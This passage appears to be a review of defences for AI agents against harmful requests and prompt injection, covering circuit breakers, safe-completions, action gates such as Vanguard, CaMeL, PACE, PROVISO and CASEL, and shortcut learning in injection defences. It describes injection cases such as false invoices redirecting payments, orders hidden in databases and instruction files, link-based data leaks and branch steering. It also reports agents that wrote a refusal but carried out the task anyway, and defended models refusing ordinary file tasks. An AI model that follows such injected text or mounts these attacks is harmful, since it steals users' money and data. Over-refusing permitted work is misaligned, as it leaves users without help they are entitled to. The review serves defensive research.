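"Original" and "new" are the two models' representations of the same text, t is the current training step, T is the total number of steps and α is a constant. The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The rerouting loss pushes the new representation of a harmful answer away from the original until the two are at right angles, and then stops. The retain loss keeps all other representations where they were. Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with the two losses weighted equally. If the training works, a model that starts on a harmful answer soon produces nonsense or a refusal.

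Zou and colleagues tested the resulting models on harmful requests under ten conditions, nine of which involved an attack. Average compliance fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral, while scores on general ability fell by less than 1%. They also trained Llama with circuit breakers on examples of harmful tool calls, then tested it on 100 requests for such calls. When the test forced the model to begin its reply with a call, compliance was more than 80% lower than without circuit breakers. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) soon reported an attack that broke the defence every time by directly altering the model's numerical inputs. Few real attackers have the access this requires, but the result suggests the original tests were too easy.

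Circuit breakers depend on a good list of harms. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, the protection was strongest for that category and similar ones. They also say the method is for content a model should never produce. Bank transfers don't fit that description, because an agent that pays invoices has to make them, and a transfer to a thief has the same form as one to a supplier.

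### Safe-completions

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI also judged the output, but made that judgement part of the reward. Their method, safe-completions, has two stages. In the first, a reasoning model receives a prompt and the relevant safety policy, then chooses whether to answer in full, give only general guidance, or decline and suggest something else. A second model filters out unsafe answers. The model in training learns from the remaining answers without seeing the policy, so it has to learn to apply the policy from memory.

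In the second stage, the model practises on prompts while two graders score each reply from 0 to 1, one for safety (s) and one for helpfulness (h). The reward is their product:

r = h × s

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full answer to the pyrotechnics question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, which multiply to a reward of 0.09. A bare refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.10. A reply that withholds the figures, explains which fire-safety standards apply and offers to draft questions for the manufacturer might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.60. The model earns the most reward by helping as much as it safely can, and nobody has to decide whether the person asking is a terrorist or a stage technician.

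OpenAI changed its policy on illegal activity to match. The policy used to depend on whether the user asked for instructions for wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier. The request still matters, because the model refuses a user who says they want to blow up a building even if the information is harmless.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in whether they were trained on safe completion or refusal. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, also had a higher share of replies rated safe than o3 (90% compared with 85%), but those two models differ in many other ways.

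GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies were also less harmful. On questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% of them could have caused moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The idea has spread beyond OpenAI, and *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing line of research that trains models to give better safe answers as well as to refuse.

This reward can miss harm done by an agent, because both graders see only the prompt and the final reply, and an agent does its damage earlier, when it calls a tool. It could send money to a thief and then write a careful, polite reply. To train an agent this way, a developer would have to grade the tool calls as well. Partial help is also harder to define for actions than for answers, which can be kept general. For a payment, it could mean preparing the transfer and leaving the user to approve it.

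### Refusals in chat and in agents

In 2024, models that refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out as agents. *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau et al., 2024) compares chat and browser versions of 100 harmful tasks. In one task, the chat version asks for an email that would persuade someone to share their social security number, and the browser version asks the agent to write that email to a particular address. OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks in chat and 74% as a browser agent, with no jailbreak in either case. Some other models attempted far fewer as agents, including Claude 3 Opus (11%) and Llama 3.1 405B (10%).

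Agents read much more text than chatbots, so Kumar and colleagues checked whether length alone explained the gap. They put a web page of about 25,000 tokens in front of each chat request, and only Google's Gemini 1.5 became more compliant. A better clue came from the agents' logs, in which some agents wrote that they could not help with the request and then clicked the button anyway. These models had learned to write a refusal but not to stop acting. Kumar and colleagues suggest that refusal training uses mostly short conversations and contains few examples of what agents do.

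*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites a similar finding by Chiang and colleagues, in which a web agent failed to refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although the same model refused all of them on its own. For *AgentHarm* (2024), Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues wrote 110 malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime. Each task requires several simulated tools. In one task, the agent has to find a forger on the dark web and order a fake passport by email. Code does most of the scoring, for instance by checking whether the agent called the right tools in the right order. An agent that completes only part of a task gets partial credit.

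| Model (2024) | Tasks refused | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% |

Newer models refuse more often. xAI's *Grok 4.1 model card* (2025) reports that the model complied with 14% of AgentHarm tasks when it reasoned before answering and 4% when it did not. It complied with 7% and 5% of harmful chat requests, respectively, so the gap between chat and agent tasks remained only when the model reasoned first. xAI still lists AgentHarm among its tests in the *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026).

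*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports the lowest rates, with browser agents built on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 each carrying out 1.2% of plainly malicious requests. GPT-4o failed a different set of tasks in 2024, but the change is too large for test design alone to explain. The improvement does not extend to disguised requests, since GPT-5.4's rate rose to 29.2% when attackers reworded them. Anthropic (2026) still looked for harmful compliance, in which a model follows a harmful request from its user, as one of two broad kinds of failure in frontier agents that summer.

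If Kumar and colleagues are right about the cause, the improvement probably came from adding agent tasks to the training, and developers may need to do the same for each new kind of agent. Resistance to prompt injection has shown a similar pattern. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted all 140 handwritten attacks in multi-step browser tasks. When the same models worked as coding agents, attacks hidden in instruction files succeeded up to 100% of the time against Sonnet and 79% against GPT-5.4. Those attacks came from outsiders, so they do not directly test whether a model recognises harmful requests, but the results suggest that caution learned with one set of tools may not carry over to another.

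### JANUS and learning to forecast

Refusal training also does little about damage that appears several steps after the action that caused it. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has set up a graphics program for its user, which depends on a particular version of a driver. The agent later plans to update that driver to train a model, but the update would break the graphics program. The update looks routine, and no attacker is involved.

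Xiong and colleagues trained a model called Vanguard to catch such cases. Vanguard is separate from the agent and works as an action gate: it reviews each step and can stop the agent. It learns to predict what an action will lead to and then judge the result, which is the skill a consequence-based defence needs.

The training data comes from simulated tasks in which one model plays the agent and another makes up the tools' responses. Xiong and colleagues cut each run at important decision points. GPT-5.5 then labelled the part before the cut as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe, and summarised what happened after it. This produced 75,180 examples. For each one, training goes through the following steps:

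- The guard reads the user's request and the run so far, and writes eight forecasts of what the agent will do next.
- For each forecast, it gives eight verdicts on whether the run is safe.
- Each verdict earns up to 0.9 for the correct label and 0.1 for the correct format.
- Each forecast earns a reward of 0.5 × (its similarity to what really happened) + 0.5 × (the average reward of its eight verdicts).
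- Training makes the guard more likely to produce forecasts and verdicts that scored above the average for their group.

The last part of the forecast's reward ties the two skills together by teaching the guard to forecast the details that matter for safety. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one forecast is that the agent will "complete the payment". This is accurate but vague. Its similarity is 0.8 and its verdicts average 0.4, so its reward is 0.6. Another forecast includes the recipient and the amount. Its similarity is only 0.7 because it gets a later step wrong, but its verdicts average 0.9, so its reward is 0.8.

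Both halves of the reward were necessary. On AgentDojo, the simulated workplaces that Chen and colleagues also used, agents under the full guard completed 68.0% of ordinary tasks. This fell to 35.1% when training rewarded forecasts only for similarity, and to 39.2% when it rewarded them only for helping the verdict. Both of these versions of the guard also let more attacks through.

Across four benchmarks, the average attack success rate was 39.7% with no guard, 23.0% with six other defences and 7.1% with Vanguard. Some of the tests count any unsafe outcome as a successful attack. The largest drop was on LPS-Bench, which tests for risks that emerge from a long plan. Vanguard cut the rate there from 84.2% to 7.5%, while the best of the other defences cut it to 32.3%. Vanguard did not reduce the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed on AgentDojo. Removing the forecasting task from training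 raised the average attack success rate on three of the benchmarks from 7.2% to 14.9%.

These results come from a single training run. The AgentDojo attacks also followed a fixed template, so the results provide little evidence of how the guard would perform against an attacker who studies it. It is also unclear how much of the success comes from judging harm. The training data includes prompt injections, and forecasts are supposed to mention when the agent is about to follow one. Vanguard may therefore have learned partly to recognise injected instructions, which is closer to what source training teaches.

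### The four invoices under a harm rule

Cases C and D have the same outcomes as under the pure harm rule. An agent trained on harm can quote the supplier's order number, and it can refuse the fraudulent payment if the user's request reveals the fraud.

In case A, the agent has to detect that the payment to the stranger doesn't match anything the user owes. Vanguard could do this because it processes the user's request alongside its forecast of the payment. The email needs no trust label, but the guard has to identify which words are the user's because it checks the payment against what the user authorised.

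In case B, the false bank details lead to a forecast like "the agent will pay the supplier $2,400 using the account on the invoice". The forecast would be correct and the payment would look fine, so better foresight of the agent's behaviour would not help. When Xiong and colleagues gave their guard a summary of what actually happened next, the average attack success rate fell only from 7.2% to 5.2%. In case B, even that summary would probably end with the bank confirming the transfer, and the user would learn of the theft weeks later, when the real supplier asked for the money.

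Training could teach an agent to check a supplier's account number against the last payment, or to ask the user to phone the supplier when the number changes. This would help whether the false details came by email, in a shared file or through a poisoned memory. For a new supplier, though, the agent has no earlier payment to compare, and the only phone number it has may be the one on the invoice.

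## The case for checking both outside the model

Whether developers train an agent to check where an instruction came from or what harm would follow, the model still makes the final decision, and it will sometimes get it wrong. In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) go further and argue that training cannot make an agent's actions safe, because the text the model reads lacks the facts that determine whether an action is safe. They would move both checks into software between the agent and its tools.

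### Authority used and authority granted

Li and Zhao begin by distinguishing harmful text from harmful actions. Disinformation does the same harm whoever asked for it, so a model can learn to recognise it from examples. But a command to delete user 7731, like the order to forward every email to Bob, can be routine or damaging depending on who gave it, even though the wording is the same.

They write auth(a) for the authority that an action a uses, and A for the authority the user granted. A safe action meets three conditions:

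- Competence: the action does what the user wanted.
- Restraint: auth(a) ⊆ A, meaning that the action uses no authority outside the grant.
- Resistance: the agent is not obeying a malicious request or an injected instruction.

The usual safety score gives an agent credit for refusing malicious requests and complying with benign ones, so it depends only on whether the request was malicious and whether the agent refused. Suppose two agents correctly file the same invoice, one with a tool that can change a single folder and the other with a tool that can change the whole account. Both get full marks because the request was benign and neither refused. No score based only on those two facts can show that the second agent used more authority than the user granted. Li and Zhao consider this excess use of authority the most common failure of agents, and cite experiments in which agents often chose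 the more powerful tool with no attacker present.

The proposed remedy is least privilege, an old rule in computer security that a program should have only the authority its task needs. Refusal is the extreme case, in which the agent uses no authority. A monitor outside the model would keep a record of the authority granted for the task. It would compare each proposed tool call with that record and check where the instruction behind the call came from, then allow the call, narrow it or refer it to a person.

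### Whether the model can know the source and the grant

Li and Zhao are right that nobody can judge the deletion from the command alone. But the model reads much more than the command it writes, so it could have the missing facts. The software around the model can use a message role to mark text that a tool returned. The user can state what the agent is allowed to do, for example by writing "pay only suppliers in my records, and no more than $5,000 in total".

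Models can also learn to use this information, as Chen and colleagues' SecPO model did when it had correct labels. Li and Zhao reply that one defence added an "untrusted-input" role, but that it required someone to identify the hostile text in advance and did worse in deployment than no defence. A role that marks everything a tool returns wouldn't require anyone to identify hostile text. The deployment result is real, but one failure doesn't show that the method can't work.

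They have a better case about the grant, because users rarely spell it out. "Pay this month's invoices" doesn't specify which suppliers to pay or how much the agent may spend. But an outside monitor doesn't have this information either until somebody writes it down, and Li and Zhao list that as the first open problem for their own proposal. Once written, the grant can go into the prompt as well as the monitor.

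The remaining argument is mainly about enforcement. A model may exceed its permissions even after reading them, and an attacker can keep rewording an email until it does. A monitor that compares an account number with a list gives the same result however persuasive the email is. Software can also track a single value, such as that account number, from the email to the payment. Message roles can't do this, because a role labels a whole message and the label doesn't carry over to a number the model copies out of it.

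Li and Zhao also take their argument as a reason to remove safety training from the model. That goes too far, because a monitor at the tools can only check tool calls. It would miss the harm from the planted line that made a shopping assistant recommend "Product 3", since that harm was in the answer to the user.

### Plans and tags in CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL, a leading system of this kind, and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It extends a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants to find Bob's address in their last email and send him a reminder about a meeting. CaMeL handles the request in four steps:

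1. A privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
2. A second, quarantined model reads the email and returns the address. It has no tools, so an order hidden in the email can't make it send anything.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and with who may read it. A value derived from another inherits its tags, so the interpreter knows that Bob's address came from the email.
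4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. It always allows the program to fetch an email, but sends one without asking only if the recipient is trusted. Otherwise it can ask the user.

The first two steps fix the possible tool calls before any model reads hostile text. Willison's original proposal stopped there, and Debenedetti and colleagues found a gap that the tags are meant to close. An attacker who can't add a step can still get the quarantined model to return the wrong address for Bob. Similarly, the order to pay a stranger in case A can't add a payment to the plan, but it might be mistaken for an invoice if the plan is to pay every invoice in the inbox.

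*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) measured what the tags add by running CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times with each of two models. With the tag checks off, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with one model and 34 with the other, and only 5 of 622 attacks succeeded. In about two-thirds of the pairings of a task with an attack, the attack needed a tool call or file that the plan would never include. With the checks on, none of 588 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 18 of the 48 runs with either model. The checks stopped the few attacks that got past the plan, but nearly halved the number of runs CaMeL completed.

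Other teams have run CaMeL on the wider AgentDojo benchmark to compare it with their own defences, and their results for CaMeL differ widely (*SecureClaw*, 2026; *APEX*, 2026; Li, Wang and colleagues, *PACE*, 2026).

| Who ran CaMeL | Attack success rate | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | 0% | 29.9% |
| *APEX* | 1.1% | 76.3% |
| Li and colleagues, three models | 0.3%, 28.1%, 36.1% | 35.1%, 60.0%, 57.0% |

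Part of the difference comes from the attacks. Li and colleagues report only the most successful group of attacks for each model, which succeeded 48% to 100% of the time with no defence. In the *APEX* tests, attacks on the undefended agent succeeded 17% of the time. But a 36% success rate is hard to reconcile with a design in which outside text can't add a step, so the teams probably also set CaMeL up differently.

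The guarantee also depends on the tags being correct. Garby and colleagues found that when a program inserted an untrusted value into a piece of fixed text, CaMeL's interpreter then treated the value as trusted. They built an alternative and used the proof checker Lean to prove its tagging rules correct.

Tags can also disappear between agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup of three agents that each ran CaMeL, without tag policies. The first asked the second for job applicants' details from a database, then told the third to send a summary to a colleague on Slack. An order hidden in the database reached the third agent inside the first agent's request. The third agent treated it as an instruction from its user and emailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels.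 In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the fix.

Even a plan that no one can alter may contain choices. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too (2026)* applies the design to agents that operate a computer's screen and describes "branch steering", in which false data makes the program take a branch that suits the attacker, even though the plan allows every step.

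### PACE and PROVISO

CaMeL plans before it reads, which doesn't suit tasks where the next step depends on what the agent finds. On AgentDyn, another agent benchmark, Li and colleagues found that CaMeL completed 0%, 3.75% and 0% of tasks with the three models. Their system, PACE, lets the agent work as usual and inspects each tool call just before it runs.

PACE checks both provenance and authority. To check provenance, it keeps a graph of which data fed into which calls. If untrusted or secret data leads to an unsafe call, PACE looks for a way to cut the path, usually by blocking the call. To check authority, software turns the user's request into permissions that limit the purpose, resources, arguments and budget, and then compares the call's expected effects with those permissions. Text written by the model can't add a permission. Like a consequence-based defence, the authority check looks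 at effects, but it judges them by what the user permitted, so it can block a harmless action that nobody requested.

Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. PACE had the lowest or joint-lowest attack success rate in 76 of 79 comparisons. On AgentDojo, the worst group of attacks succeeded 0%, 5.1% and 8.1% of the time, and usefulness fell by less than three percentage points. They also ran an adaptive search on 30 attacks that went beyond the user's grant. It succeeded in 21 cases against the undefended agent and in none against PACE, though with only 30 cases the true rate against PACE could be as high as 11.4%.

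The tested version is looser than the one the proofs cover. It can let a call through when the provenance check blocks it but the authority check accepts it. Results for each check on a sample of cases suggest why. On AgentDojo, either check alone cut the attack success rate from 37.4% to zero, but the agent's usefulness fell from 76.8% with no defence to 13.6% with the provenance check alone and 64.6% with the authority check alone.

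*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces written rules with a small trained network between the agent and its tools. Its inputs are text from the user and developer, text from outside sources, the agent's proposed action and an alternative action, each labeled with its role. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to a particular account, but the invoice contains a line redirecting the payment to a different one. The amount may come from the invoice, but the recipient has to come from the user. The network learns from past outcomes to predict how safe and useful each action would be and picks the better one, without this rule being programmed in. It can therefore select the payment to the right account, whereas a simple gate could only block the payment.

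On AgentDojo, attacks against PROVISO succeeded 0.28% of the time, and PROVISO completed 87.6% of ordinary tasks. For SecAlign, one of the training methods described earlier, the figures were 3.46% and 88.7%. On a separate test of unsafe tool calls, PROVISO missed one unsafe call and blocked five safe ones. However, Yan and colleagues fitted a separate network to each benchmark and did not test attacks designed to beat PROVISO. On AgentDojo, PROVISO also chose between two complete attempts at the task, both already run in a copy of the environment, and a real bank is unlikely to provide such a copy.

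PROVISO is further evidence against Li and Zhao's premise, since it is a trained network that uses a source label well. It also shows that a check outside the agent can itself be a learned model, and learned models can make mistakes.

### Case B under a tag check

In case B, a CaMeL-style program would handle the false invoice by fetching the emails, having the quarantined model extract each account number and amount, and calling the payment tool. The interpreter would tag the account number as coming from an email. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would then block the payment, even though no model had detected the fraud. It would also block payment of every honest invoice, as the stricter source rule does.

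The developer could let the program ask the user about each untrusted recipient, but the user would then have to notice that the number differs from last month's. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves warn of user fatigue, which Willison describes as the point where people constantly asked for approval say yes to everything.

A better option is to look for the account number in data the thief can't edit. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) has the developer list sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. Its gate rejects a recipient that appears only in untrusted content, but accepts one that also appears in trusted data. If the user's supplier list counts as trusted, the supplier's usual account passes and the thief's fails. The developer has to choose the trusted fields carefully, because in one of the paper's examples the attacker's account number arrives inside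 a transaction record, which a developer might easily assume was safe. A new supplier's account would also fail until the user entered it.

Garby and colleagues tried a third option, in which the plan can declare beforehand that data from a certain file may reach a payment. Their agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked it to make a payment by following instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without such declarations, the agent blocked this attack, but with one of the models it completed 30 of 48 ordinary runs, down from 36. Debenedetti and colleagues had already excluded this kind of attack from those CaMeL is meant to stop. *APEX* also excludes cases in which the user has authorised both the action and the use of the data but the result is harmful. It leaves those cases to a safety policy written for the task.

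Other researchers have tried to make the tags more precise. *ROPE* (2026) calls this kind of attack value manipulation, and *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) calls it parameter poisoning. The second paper's defence checks whether a source has the authority to settle a particular fact. An invoice, for example, might settle the amount but not the account. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that even a trusted source can supply the wrong value. An agent could copy another supplier's account number from the user's own records, and the tag would correctly show that the number came from a trusted source.

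### Limiting the damage

OpenAI assumes that some attacks will fool the agent and tries to limit what a fooled agent can do. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. No worker catches every lie, so separate software caps the refunds each customer can receive, whatever story the customer tells.

The same reasoning applies to the sinks in OpenAI's source-and-sink model. One sink is opening a link, because a web address can carry data. An attacker can trick an agent into opening an address that ends with the user's private details, then read them in the website's logs. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that ChatGPT's software checks whether the exact address already appears in an index of the public web, compiled without access to users' conversations. If it does, the address probably contains no secrets and the agent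 can open it. Otherwise, the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning. A list of approved sites would not be enough, because a trusted site may redirect the agent to a hostile one.

This check doesn't depend on who told the agent to open the link, so it works wherever the instruction came from. It still relies partly on provenance, because it tests whether the address existed independently of the conversation. OpenAI says the check protects only against leaks through the address itself and doesn't make the page trustworthy. In principle, an attacker could also publish one page for each letter of the alphabet and get the agent to open them in an order that spells out a password.

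Checking every action this closely would be slow and would add to user fatigue. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, propose spending more scrutiny on actions that are likely to go wrong, would do more harm and are harder to undo. For each tool call, their software estimates the probability p that the call is wrong and the harm c it would then do, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then picks the option m with the lowest total cost:

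cost(m) = γₘ × p × c + (computing and human effort that m takes)

Here γₘ is the share of errors that remain after option m. Running the call directly takes no effort and leaves every error. With typical settings from the paper, an automatic check takes 0.02 units of effort and leaves 42% of errors, while human approval takes about 0.054 units and leaves 4%.

A web search and a bank transfer might each have a 20% chance of being wrong. If c is 0.05 for the search, the expected loss from running it directly is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, which is less than the effort of any check, so the software runs it. If c is 0.9 for the transfer, the expected loss from running it directly is 0.18. Including the effort of checking, the total falls to 0.096 with an automatic check and 0.061 with human approval, so the software asks a person. Reversibility determines which options are available. For instance, the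 software can try a reversible change in a sandbox, but not a final payment.

In simulations where every method used the same computing effort, 7.0% of tasks under CASEL included a seriously harmful error. The figure was 14.8% for a gate based only on the probability of error, and 15.5% for a version of CASEL limited to automatic checks. A simpler gate that ranked actions by p × c had a slightly lower rate than CASEL, at 5.8%, but sent 45% more actions to a person. Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each kind of check works, so their results compare ways of allocating scrutiny and don't show how much harm CASEL would prevent in practice.

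In Case B, the decision depends heavily on the estimate of p, the chance of error. Because the false invoice looks normal, the software might put p at 2%. The expected harm of making the payment directly would then be 0.018, less than the effort of any check, so the software would send the money to the thief. A fixed rule that a person must confirm the first payment to any new account would apply regardless of this estimate.

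### When two layers fail together

OpenAI reports that training defeats most of the attacks it sees on ChatGPT, and that Safe Url, an outside check, is there for the rest. If the two layers fail independently, far fewer attacks get through than with either layer alone. For example, if training missed 5% of attacks and the outside check missed 10%, together they would miss 0.5% (0.05 × 0.10).

The correct formula is

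P(both fail) = P(training fails) × P(gate fails, given that training failed)

and the last term may be much larger than 10%. Suppose that five in every hundred attacks are false invoices like the one in case B. Training stops everything else, but misses these because they contain no instruction. The gate misses five other attacks, and it also misses the false invoices because the payments look normal. The layers still miss 5% and 10% separately, but together they miss 5%, ten times what multiplication suggests. The gate has added nothing.

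Results for the two checks in PACE were similar. On MSB, a set of attacks through connected tools, 24.8% of attacks succeeded with neither check, 7.1% with the provenance check alone and 4.5% with the authority check alone. With both checks, 5.8% succeeded, compared with the roughly 1.3% expected if the checks failed independently (24.8% × 7.1/24.8 × 4.5/24.8). One likely reason is that the authority check can overrule the provenance check, so an attack doesn't always have to get past both.

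*APEX* had better results from two checks that work in different ways. Before the agent reads any outside text, software turns the user's request into a contract that lists the allowed actions and where each argument may come from. The first check rejects any call that it can't reconstruct from this contract. The second plants unique tokens in the outside text, where no legitimate step would copy them. If a token turns up in a proposed action, the outside text has influenced the agent in a way the user didn't authorise. On MCPTox, which hides attacks in tools and their descriptions, 36.2% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 6.5% with the first check alone and 4.2% with the second alone. With both checks, none succeeded, whereas about 0.7% would have if the checks had failed independently.

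In *APEX*, a call has to pass both checks, and on MCPTox each caught what the other missed.

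## Does training teach the source of an instruction, or only the look of an attack?

A trained model, unlike a gate built on written rules, follows a rule that nobody wrote down. Developers have to infer that rule from the attacks the model resists, and several different rules would lead it to resist the same attacks.

Suppose that every attack in the training data arrives in an email, comes at the end of the prompt and contains the word "ignore", and that no harmless example has any of these features. The model could learn to disobey emails, whatever comes last, or any sentence containing "ignore". Each rule would score perfectly in training and on any test built the same way. But a model that learned the keyword rule would refuse a user who types "ignore the March invoice, the supplier has sent a corrected one", and would pay when a stranger's email asks it to "kindly settle the attached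 balance as well".

Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning. The model relies on a feature that happens to predict the right answer in its training data, instead of the one that makes it right. This is a serious problem for a defence, because attackers choose the wording of their text and often its position, but they usually can't choose its label.

### The same words in a different role

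The usual tests can't detect such a shortcut because they always put the attack in the less trusted role. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested the same words in both roles. They wrote system messages that set a limit, such as telling a finance bot to decline requests for specific investment advice, and then had the user ask for what the limit ruled out. They also added a sentence telling the model to ignore the limit, placing it in the user's message in one version and in the system message in the other. Only the author of the system message had the authority to lift the limit.

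They ran this test on GPT-3.5 before and after training it on data modelled on the 2024 instruction hierarchy. The original model refused 100% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 74% when it was in the system message. The trained model refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time, so training had almost erased the effect of the role. The test is imperfect, since a system message that sets a limit and then lifts it contradicts itself and refusing is defensible, but both models faced the same contradiction.

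Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples to find out what models use instead of a message's role. In each example, the user's text looked like a command, but the model had to treat it as data. The trained model resisted many attacks it had never seen, but its answers barely changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages. It had learned to follow certain kinds of task, such as checking grammar, wherever they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised its resistance to one set of hijacking attacks from 33% to 72%.

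The improved model had learned another shortcut, obeying whatever came nearest the start of the prompt. Many real system messages open with general remarks such as "You are an AI assistant". Putting a few of these before the real instruction cut the model's score on a simple password-checking test from 100% to below 50%. More training examples reduced this problem too, but Wang and colleagues expect new shortcuts to keep appearing.

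### Position, trigger words and unfamiliar topics

Shortcuts can also make a model fail at harmless tasks. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used test prompts without attacks to look for such failures in StruQ and SecAlign, two of the defences that train a model to separate a trusted prompt from untrusted data.

To test the effect of position, they put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. The table shows how often each model gave no usable answer to questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

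| Model and defence | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3, SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral, SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

The Llama results are hard to interpret because the second question was in a field reserved for untrusted data. The system message asked for answers to both questions, but these defences train a model to ignore commands in that field, which may explain the missing answers. The Mistral results are clearer because both questions were part of the same trusted instruction and only their position differed. An agent's prompt usually ends with the latest tool output, so a model that has learned to disregard the end of its prompt would resist many injections but also miss information it needs.

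Li and colleagues tested trigger words with 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words common in attacks. Increases in false refusals of 40 to 50 percentage points came from separate classifiers that screen prompts before a model receives them. The researchers summarise this as an increase of up to 50% from a single word, but each prompt had three. One classifier, Lakera Guard, rejected 58.5% of the trigger prompts and 9.1% of a different set of harmless prompts. It still rejected 47.7% of the trigger prompts after the trigger words were removed, so those words accounted for only about 11 points. Removing them had a larger effect on another classifier, ProtectAI v2, whose rejections fell from 53.9% to 23.8%.

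The effect on the trained models was smaller. When asked whether each trigger prompt was an injection, Llama 3 with no defence wrongly flagged 7.1% of them. The rate was 12.4% with StruQ and 15.9% with SecAlign. Mistral with SecAlign flagged none.

The evidence about unfamiliar topics is weaker. On three sets of exam questions, Llama's average accuracy fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ, and Mistral's fell from 23.3% to 10.1% with SecAlign. Li and colleagues attribute these losses to subjects that the defence training did not cover, but they did not compare familiar subjects with unfamiliar ones. Three of the four averages for defended models also match the results of the two-question test, so the losses seem to include the unanswered second questions. When MMLU questions came first, Llama's accuracy fell from 68.0% to 60.0% with StruQ and 55.0% with SecAlign, and Mistral's fell from 45.5%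 to about 30% with either defence. Training clearly did some damage, but unfamiliar topics may not have caused it.

### Failures before the agent reads anything

Shortcuts could do more damage in an agent, where one refusal can hold up a whole task. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave defended and undefended models 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo. At the first step, when the agent had only its system message and the user's request, undefended models failed to produce a valid action in 2% to 3% of tasks, compared with 46% to 77% for models with StruQ or SecAlign. In one task, the user asked for a quarterly report in a documents folder. Llama 3 with SecAlign replied that it could not interact with file systems, although the system message listed tools for doing so.

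An injection cannot have caused these failures, because the agent had not yet read any outside text. But not all of them look like shortcuts. StruQ's failures were mostly malformed tool calls, which suggests that training had damaged the model's ability to use tools. SecAlign's failures were refusals, which may also reflect how the researchers trained it. In the training example they give, the preferred response to a poisoned file begins with a refusal, so the model could have improved its training score by refusing more often.

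The agent could retry after a failed step, up to a limit of ten steps. Llama 3 with StruQ failed the first step in 77% of tasks but still completed 80.4% of them, compared with 86.6% for the undefended model. Mistral with SecAlign rarely recovered, and completed 1.0% of tasks, compared with 50.5% without the defence.

Li and Zhao also argue that defence training can make a model less safe. In their example, a user asks the agent to remove user 7731 to demonstrate an account deletion feature "as part of QA testing". Undefended Llama 3 refused because it could not verify that the deletion was authorised. With StruQ, it called the deletion tool.

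That single exchange doesn't show how often this happens. On a set of 289 attack prompts, Llama 3 refused 82.7% when undefended, 37.4% with StruQ and 26.7% with SecAlign. These figures exaggerate the difference, because the researchers chose 160 of the prompts on the grounds that an undefended model refused them and a defended one complied. They say the set is meant to show what kinds of failure occur, not how common they are. In a fairer comparison, on 500 attack prompts that weren't selected this way, Llama 3.1 refused 79.6% and the version with Meta-SecAlign refused 68.0%.

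The deletion request is also a poor test of whether a model has learned about sources. It comes from the user, so a pure source rule gives the agent no reason to refuse it, as in case C. If the drop in refusals is real, training a model to follow its user may have weakened its existing caution about harm.

### Measuring which role a model takes text to have

A model that obeys an injected command may have failed to detect the label marking the command's source, or it may have detected the label but not used it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tried to distinguish these two cases. They placed passages of ordinary web text under each of five labels: system, user, tool, the model's reply and the model's private reasoning. They then trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict the label from the model's internal representation of each token. Because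 every passage appeared under all five labels, the probe could learn only from how the label changed the representation, not from the words.

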